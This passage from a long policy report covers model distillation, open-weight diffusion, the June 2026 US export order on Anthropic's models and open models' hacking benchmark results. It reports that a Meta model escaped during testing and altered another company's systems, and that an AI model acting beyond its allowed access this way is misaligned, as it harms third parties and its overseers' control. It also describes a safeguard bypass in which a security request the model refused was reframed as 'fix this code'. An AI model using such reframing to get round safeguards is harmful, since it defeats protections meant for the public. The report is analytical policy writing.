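| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
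|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came close to its teacher in mathematics but scored more than nine points lower in science, and the smaller ones were further behind. DeepSeek also had full access to R1's reasoning, which a company querying a rival's service would have to extract against the provider's wishes.

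Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, used these results to ask whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. It concluded, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. The amount of text needed is not the main obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

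Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, while the other two companies' data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. After Kimi K3 appeared, he argued that distillation was becoming less important because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Another model's answers can prepare it for this stage but can't replace its own attempts, which use most of the computing power. He also thought that Claude Fable 5 had come out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which partly supports the Chinese ministry's argument about timing. However, Kimi K3 could still have been distilled from older American models.

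Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise says distillation helps get a model started on reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, ending distillation would probably set some laboratories back temporarily. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

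None of these writers has inspected the Chinese companies' training data, and the American agencies may have unpublished information. On the public evidence, though, distillation seems to save the companies months on particular skills, but the Chinese industry doesn't seem to depend on it. If so, even a complete ban on distillation would leave a capable Chinese industry in place.

A complete ban is unlikely. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Lambert thinks stopping distillation through scattered accounts would be almost impossible and that restricting chips would do far more. One effective defence, which Epoch AI mentions, is for developers to keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A developer might therefore become more secretive because of its rivals, even without any rule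 on weights.

### Should governments try to stop the spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments can't enforce limits on the spread of AI. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, states and large companies can afford the training, and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also think restriction makes society fragile. If only a few companies may offer advanced models, a flaw in one of them affects everybody who depends on it, and people who have relied on restricting a capability will be badly prepared when it spreads. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, regardless of who has the models.

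The LLaMA leak supports part of this, because Meta's takedown requests could not remove the file from circulation. Distillation supports more of it, because it gives a rival some of a model's ability even when the weights are perfectly secure. However, the leaks are poor evidence that the spread of weights is harmless. LLaMA and Miqu were far weaker than today's leading models, so a society that coped with them might not cope with a model that helps people make weapons. The leaks are equally poor evidence that security is futile, because both developers had already shared their files with others.

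Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that compares chips to enriched uranium. They want developers and governments to guard the weights of the most capable models like dangerous materials, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Judging by the two leaks, a developer that wants to keep its weights secret should first stop giving out copies. Security at RAND's level 3 would also stop many of the attackers that most concern Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

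Distilling a guarded model can mean running thousands of accounts and then training a large model on the results. A terrorist group could hardly do that, but a well-funded company can. If the company publishes its weights, the group can download a model with some of the guarded model's abilities. Guarding the original would then have delayed the group only until the publication.

Delaying a thief may still justify the effort of securing weights. Suppose an open model matches a closed one ten months after the closed model appears. A thief who copies the closed model's weights in the first month gets that capability nine months early, and good security prevents this. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind, which suggests that the real gap is often about this long. It would be longer for an ability that open developers find hard to reproduce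 or choose not to release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction is weaker if a delay of months counts as success, because their own remedy also takes time. Software companies need to fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them, and a few months' warning could help a great deal. But many of those companies would need access to the model to find the flaws. The value of the delay therefore depends on whether developers let defenders use a model while keeping its weights secure.

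## Export controls on hacking tools and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Attackers and defenders in computer security use many of the same tools, so an export control aimed at one group tends to restrict the other. Governments learned this after 2013, when their attempt to require export licenses for spyware alarmed the researchers who find and report software flaws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two AI models that are good at finding such flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped rewrite the earlier control, thought the department was repeating the mistake.

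### Spyware and the 2013 control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, which each member then writes into its own law. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists discovered that European companies had sold, or offered to sell, software for spying on dissidents' computers to governments in the region. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its list, mainly to require licences for this trade.

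Under the definition, intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data, changes data, or makes the device run instructions from outside. The members controlled the products for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

This wording fits both commercial spyware and exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then sends it to the software's maker with an explanation. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could be controlled technology. Companies under attack share the same sort of information across borders, often within hours. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, served on the American expert group that renegotiated the control. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm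 US Cyber Defense*, on the company's website, that the wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence.

In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Under the deemed-export rule, some companies would have needed licences for their foreign staff to work on exploits inside the United States. BIS received more than 200 comments, most critical, and Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to change the wording. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The new American rule took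 effect in March 2022. It lets companies send most of these tools to most foreign customers without a licence but still requires one for sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

The best-known sign of a chilling effect came from Japan, which had already put the control into its own law. HP sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest with prizes for breaking into phones and browsers, and passed the flaws to the manufacturers. In 2015 it withdrew from the contest's mobile edition in Tokyo because its lawyers saw no simple way to handle the entries legally. That year a British student also cut working exploits from his published dissertation, citing the control along with his university's ethics rules. In both cases people held back legitimate work out of caution, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the flaws that researchers never reported.

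The control also had no clear effect on spyware sales, which were still flourishing ten years after it began. It did give some governments a way to act against particular sellers. Italy withdrew a broad export licence from the Milan company Hacking Team in 2016, after a hacker published its internal documents, and German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But officials can also grant licences. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

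### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed most cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

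At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such letters impose a licence requirement on one company. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in any country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

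Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that it disagreed with the directive but was complying, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

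Accounts of the days before the letter differ. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials approved the release and then changed their minds.

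Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Three days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence and legal basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. In the second week, co-founder Tom Brown led much of the negotiation for Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

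On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could again provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex to his new letter, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a Reuters report, says more than 100 organisations were approved. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

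### The two powers Lutnick cited

In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground depended on 4E091, the control on weights that BIS was no longer enforcing.

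The letter went further than section 744.22 seems to allow. That section covers military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, so an accountant in Canada needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing misuse, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

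Intelligence services can open accounts in any country, as the disguised accounts in the distillation dispute suggest. An official could cite this to defend the wide scope, but the same argument would justify restricting Americans, because a foreign service could also use an American's account.

The other ground raises a question of procedure. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members ask, among other things, whether the department completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they say section 4817 requires. Lutnick presumably used a letter because that process would have taken much longer than an evening.

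### Is using a model an export?

Customers in this dispute sent text to Anthropic's servers and received text back, so no weights file crossed a border. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been treating as the export. He thinks there is at least a plausible legal framework for the order but doubts that it covers every use of the models (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

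| What counts as the export | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach the file | Customers never receive it |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Lutnick's letter did not name any |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

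As Anthropic described it, the order was of the broadest kind. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that businesses have relied on those opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

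For foreigners inside the United States, the legal question is whether Anthropic "released" its technology to them. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code.

The government could reply that access slowly transfers a model's capability, because foreign laboratories distil American models, as Anthropic itself had complained. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source. This is a good legal answer. For policy, distillation is a reason to watch for accounts that send huge numbers of requests, since a customer who asks a few questions a day is not copying a model.

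The case for controlling particular answers is stronger. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already covers an answer that contains controlled technical information, whoever or whatever wrote it. The article does not discuss the June order. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment. In at least one category, each model answered plain questions with information that was probably controlled, and the testers did not try to bypass the safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the information was right.

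Under this theory, a developer has to stop a model from giving certain answers to certain people. Fable 5's safeguards did roughly that for everyone. As Rozenshtein says, a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether the safeguards worked.

No court ruled on the June 2026 order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final decision after the government changed its rules.

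### "Fix this code"

The government acted because someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the bypass enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the evidence officials gave it was only verbal and showed a narrow bypass that revealed minor, already known flaws.

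Anthropic privately showed Moussouris the research paper and asked for her opinion. The researchers had asked several models to review code for security problems, using both open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, through a series of manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this the ordinary daily work of a defender.

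A script that tests a repair has to try the original attack and see whether it still works. This may explain why Sacks and Moussouris described the same results so differently.

Anthropic later compared Fable 5 with other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If these results are right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But it used code with fairly easy flaws, and weaker models are a poor guide to what Fable 5 might have done with harder ones if the same request had got past its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

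Anthropic also distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to have a model withdrawn, no developer could release anything. That is probably true, but a government could reasonably set a stricter standard for a model whose underlying abilities are unusually dangerous.

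According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the security experts who signed an open letter against the order accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits. They objected that other models could do the same, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order took the best tools from defenders. The letter had 42 signatures when iTnews counted and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, but they wanted any controls to rest on scientific evaluation and open rule-making.

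These arguments are in tension. Defenders lost little when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline if other models were as good. But if the two models were much better, an attacker who got past the safeguards would also have gained from them. The signatories can hold both positions only by distinguishing the particular demonstration, which many models could match, from the models' overall abilities.

### How close the comparison with Wassenaar is

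Moussouris compares the order with the 2013 control because both harmed defence while, in her view, doing nothing to stop attackers. She also joked about reviving the encryption-era protest T-shirts, this time to declare the words "fix this code" a munition. She is right about the underlying problem. Neither control could separate defensive exploits and repair scripts from offensive ones, because the difference depends on who has them and why.

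In 2013 the Wassenaar negotiators described a class of tools too broadly. Lutnick's 2026 order instead named two products and a very large group of people, and defenders lost access because Anthropic could not separate that group from everyone else. More careful technical wording would have solved much of the Wassenaar problem, but in 2026 Anthropic would also have needed a way to check nationality.

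The Wassenaar exemption, in place since 2017, depends on what a person is doing, so anyone disclosing a vulnerability qualifies, whereas the June 2026 exemption applied only to those listed in Lutnick's annex. A small security firm could use the Wassenaar exemption without asking anyone, but had no evident way to claim the June 2026 one. The first 2026 exemption did come sooner, after two weeks, while the Wassenaar members took four years.

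Her claim that the order did nothing to impede attackers is roughly right for Mythos 5, since only vetted partners had it. It is too strong for Fable 5, which the public could use. Any attacker who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards lost access to the model on 12 June along with everyone else, though other models offered comparable help. Under the Wassenaar control, by contrast, an attacker who already had a tool could keep using it.

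Moussouris also predicted that the behaviour in the paper could not be fixed without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding, which is roughly the kind of drawback Moussouris predicted.

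### What defenders and foreign customers lost

In early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. They used it to look for flaws in software that many people depend on, so their loss of access was probably more serious than that of most Fable users. They still had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during the 18 days, and a delay that short may have done little lasting damage.

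Security experts were more worried about what developers would do next. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the organiser of the open letter, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports the fear that developers will remove abilities that defenders already use. The new classifier is a mild example. Companies may also become less willing to report a bypass if doing so could take a partner's product off the market, although Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit bypasses through a public programme.

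Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off without warning. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, says the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as giving "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

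*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that none of this was coincidence and calls GLM-5.2 the market's reply. It gives no evidence that the order caused any of the releases, and the timing makes that unlikely for GLM-5.2. Training and testing a large model takes months, so Z.ai could at most have brought forward a launch or rewritten its advertising in one night. Sakana's slogan is better evidence because it shows a company using American export controls to sell a product, but it doesn't show how many customers switched.

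Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, because it came from more than a year of competition in which many of these models were much cheaper. The order gave foreign buyers another reason to use Chinese models, as many already did. Brokat, the German firm that sold strong encryption to banks when American companies could not, gained in a similar way, but it had several years to win customers, while the June order lasted less than three weeks.

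The order could also have hurt American laboratories at home, though less than Graylin and Rosenwasser claim. They say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule exempts. Still, for two weeks the order barred some of Anthropic's staff from the models whose safeguards the government wanted the company to improve.

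### Secrecy on the government's side

In this case the government was more secretive than the developer, although the claim that regulation leads to secrecy is usually about developers. An is-informed letter is a private message to one company. The public first learned of this one from Anthropic, and, according to the Harvard essay, Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The government did not publish the evidence behind the letter, so other developers could not know which model abilities or faults in their safeguards might lead to them receiving one.

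The end of the dispute was hardly more open. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen the organisations that got Mythos 5 back. According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June committed Anthropic to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing models, and reporting malicious activity. The exact terms are secret. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He set no criteria for that decision and offered no hearing or appeal. The law firm's criticism deserves some caution because its lawyers represented Legion, but the Ninth Circuit found similar faults in the encryption rules in 1999.

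Government pressure made one release less open to the public, but both OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the government more than before. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and said it would quickly share information about serious bypasses. Neither company is known to have hidden a project or moved it abroad.

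Over a longer period, developers might respond less helpfully, by keeping capable models internal. Anthropic drew the order by releasing a model that outsiders could test. If a company let only its own engineers use an equally capable model, outsiders could not attack it, and a report like Amazon's would be less likely. The ban on foreign employees removes part of that advantage because it also applied to work inside Anthropic, but BIS would have to know about an internal model before it could send a letter.

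### The case for the order

The strongest point in the order's favour is that it worked at once. Anthropic alone held the weights its customers relied on, so it could withdraw both models worldwide in a few hours. Meta could not do that with LLaMA after the 2023 leak. If officials had believed that Fable 5 could help a foreign military break into power stations or banks, months of public consultation would have been hard to defend, and they had no quicker process designed for AI. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the use of such blunt tools on the lack of a trusted procedure for evaluating models.

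The safeguards also improved. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new versions and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The improvement is limited support for the government's case. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the fault was small, and if Anthropic would have trained the new classifier anyway, the order only sped up the work. Sacks says Anthropic had refused to act, while Anthropic says it had not seen a harmful result to act on. The House members asked the department when it had first raised the problem and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix it. The answers would do much to settle whether the order was necessary.

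Even critics of the order accepted that governments may need a power of this kind. Anthropic said in its first statement that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei had called for such a power days earlier. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step within existing law: BIS could publish a temporary control for models with specified technical features, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. A published threshold would also let people ask whether foreign models exceeded it. One foreign model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the one exploit at the centre of the dispute, and Lutnick could not shut it down by writing to the company.

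## Kimi K3 and the proposals to restrict open-weight models in the United States

Lutnick's order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic held the only copies of its models that customers could use. American officials have no such control over a foreign model whose weights are public. A month after the order, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, officials in Washington discussed several ways to keep Americans from using such models. By late November they had not banned the models or punished their developers, and they had left open-weight models out of the government's new safety reviews.

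### Earlier proposals

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the State Department had commissioned. It said the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

California's legislature passed a milder bill, SB 1047, later that year. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The bill did not forbid open release, and the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

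Senator Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research. Downloading R1 would arguably have counted as an import under the bill, which did not become law.

Federal officials were more cautious about restrictions. The Center for European Policy Analysis noted in 2024 that an agency of the Commerce Department had advised against restricting the open-weight models then available but wanted the government to keep the power to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security took much the same position in its 2025 rule.

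### July 2026 in Washington

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and let customers use the hosted model immediately. It published the weights on 27 July. Most of the argument in Washington took place in the eleven days between those dates.

On 20 July Axios reported that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings as alternatives to an outright ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of that report, says that the previous year the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply listed organisations with controlled goods, software or technology. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions reports of a possible executive order aimed at open models themselves.

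Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable and of using export-controlled NVIDIA servers through Thailand. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Moonshot AI published the weights five days after that, on the date it had planned, so the threats evidently did not deter it.

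Much of the American technology industry also opposed restrictions. The Open Source Initiative counts more than 20 large companies, plus an association of 200 small ones, that urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) credits NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association with much of the campaign's success.

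Both sides had money at stake. NVIDIA sells the processors on which people run open models, and small companies save money by using open models. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to these models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better models. Stout replies that Linux copied many functions of Windows without stopping investment in software, and that companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. His comparison is less convincing because writing an operating system costs less than training a leading model.

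### The review that left out open weights

On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies how it would test new models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that developers would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. Submission would be voluntary, though executives thought it risky to refuse.

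The government did not publish the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. People might already have downloaded the weights by then.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry campaign went too far. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't see why their developers should therefore be excused from safety tests. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during a security test in 2026 and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy finds it senseless that this plan should exempt the newer model from safety tests.

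He is right that the exemption is backwards, because a developer can't withdraw published weights if a test later finds a fault. But the exemption may have changed little for Meta, because Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its closed models either.

The exemption is also relevant to the secrecy claim because it gives a developer who dislikes government review a reason to publish its weights, as the exclusion in the 2025 rule did. Both policies placed demands on closed models and exempted open ones, so if either affected developers' choices, it should have pushed them towards openness.

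### What the government had done by late November

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation. It describes a combination of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* calls this a "name and shame" campaign, though Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. One of the federal government's own websites had used a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

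The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after investigating American companies' use of Chinese models for seven months. The committees recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thinks building an American alternative is the right idea. He calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, which he suspects is true of any AI system.

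### How well Kimi K3 could hack

Four days before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released test results for the hosted model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, from causing a crash to full code execution, which means making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. But it did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models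 did so on an average of 20.

The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

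The testers caution that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route for the attack, and that the model started with access to the network. They add that Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' scores. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

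The testers also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Despite its lower scores, Kimi K3 might therefore be more useful than a closed model to a criminal who cannot get round the closed model's safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack weakly defended networks without human help. They add that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which organisations can fix without AI.

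The test result soon went out of date. On 14 August Z.ai said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 160 gigabytes and fit on two H200 processors. The hardware requirements that keep most people from running Kimi K3 are therefore a much smaller obstacle to running GLM-5.3.

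According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Z.ai and may gain from restrictions on it, but CAISI's parent agency called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

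### How far open models are behind

The lag between open and closed models is the age of a closed model when an open one matches it. Published figures for recent models range from four to seven months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines one of the two in more detail. Epoch AI's estimate, which Mahmood (2026) cites in testimony to Congress, compares countries.

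| Measured by | What the figure compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the leading American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models, overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
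| UK AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure compares models by nationality, so it is only a rough guide to open-weight models, although many leading Chinese models are open. It is also an average over several years, while the two institutes assessed particular models near their release. The gap also depends on the skill tested. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, and closer on short tasks than on long attacks. UK AISI is less confident in its result for long attacks because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to get the best out of them.

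A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a closed model from February, a lag of four months. But in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, so an open model that matched February's best was far behind June's best. This is why Kimi K3 could beat GLM-5.2 and still achieve no full code executions, while the leading closed models averaged 20.

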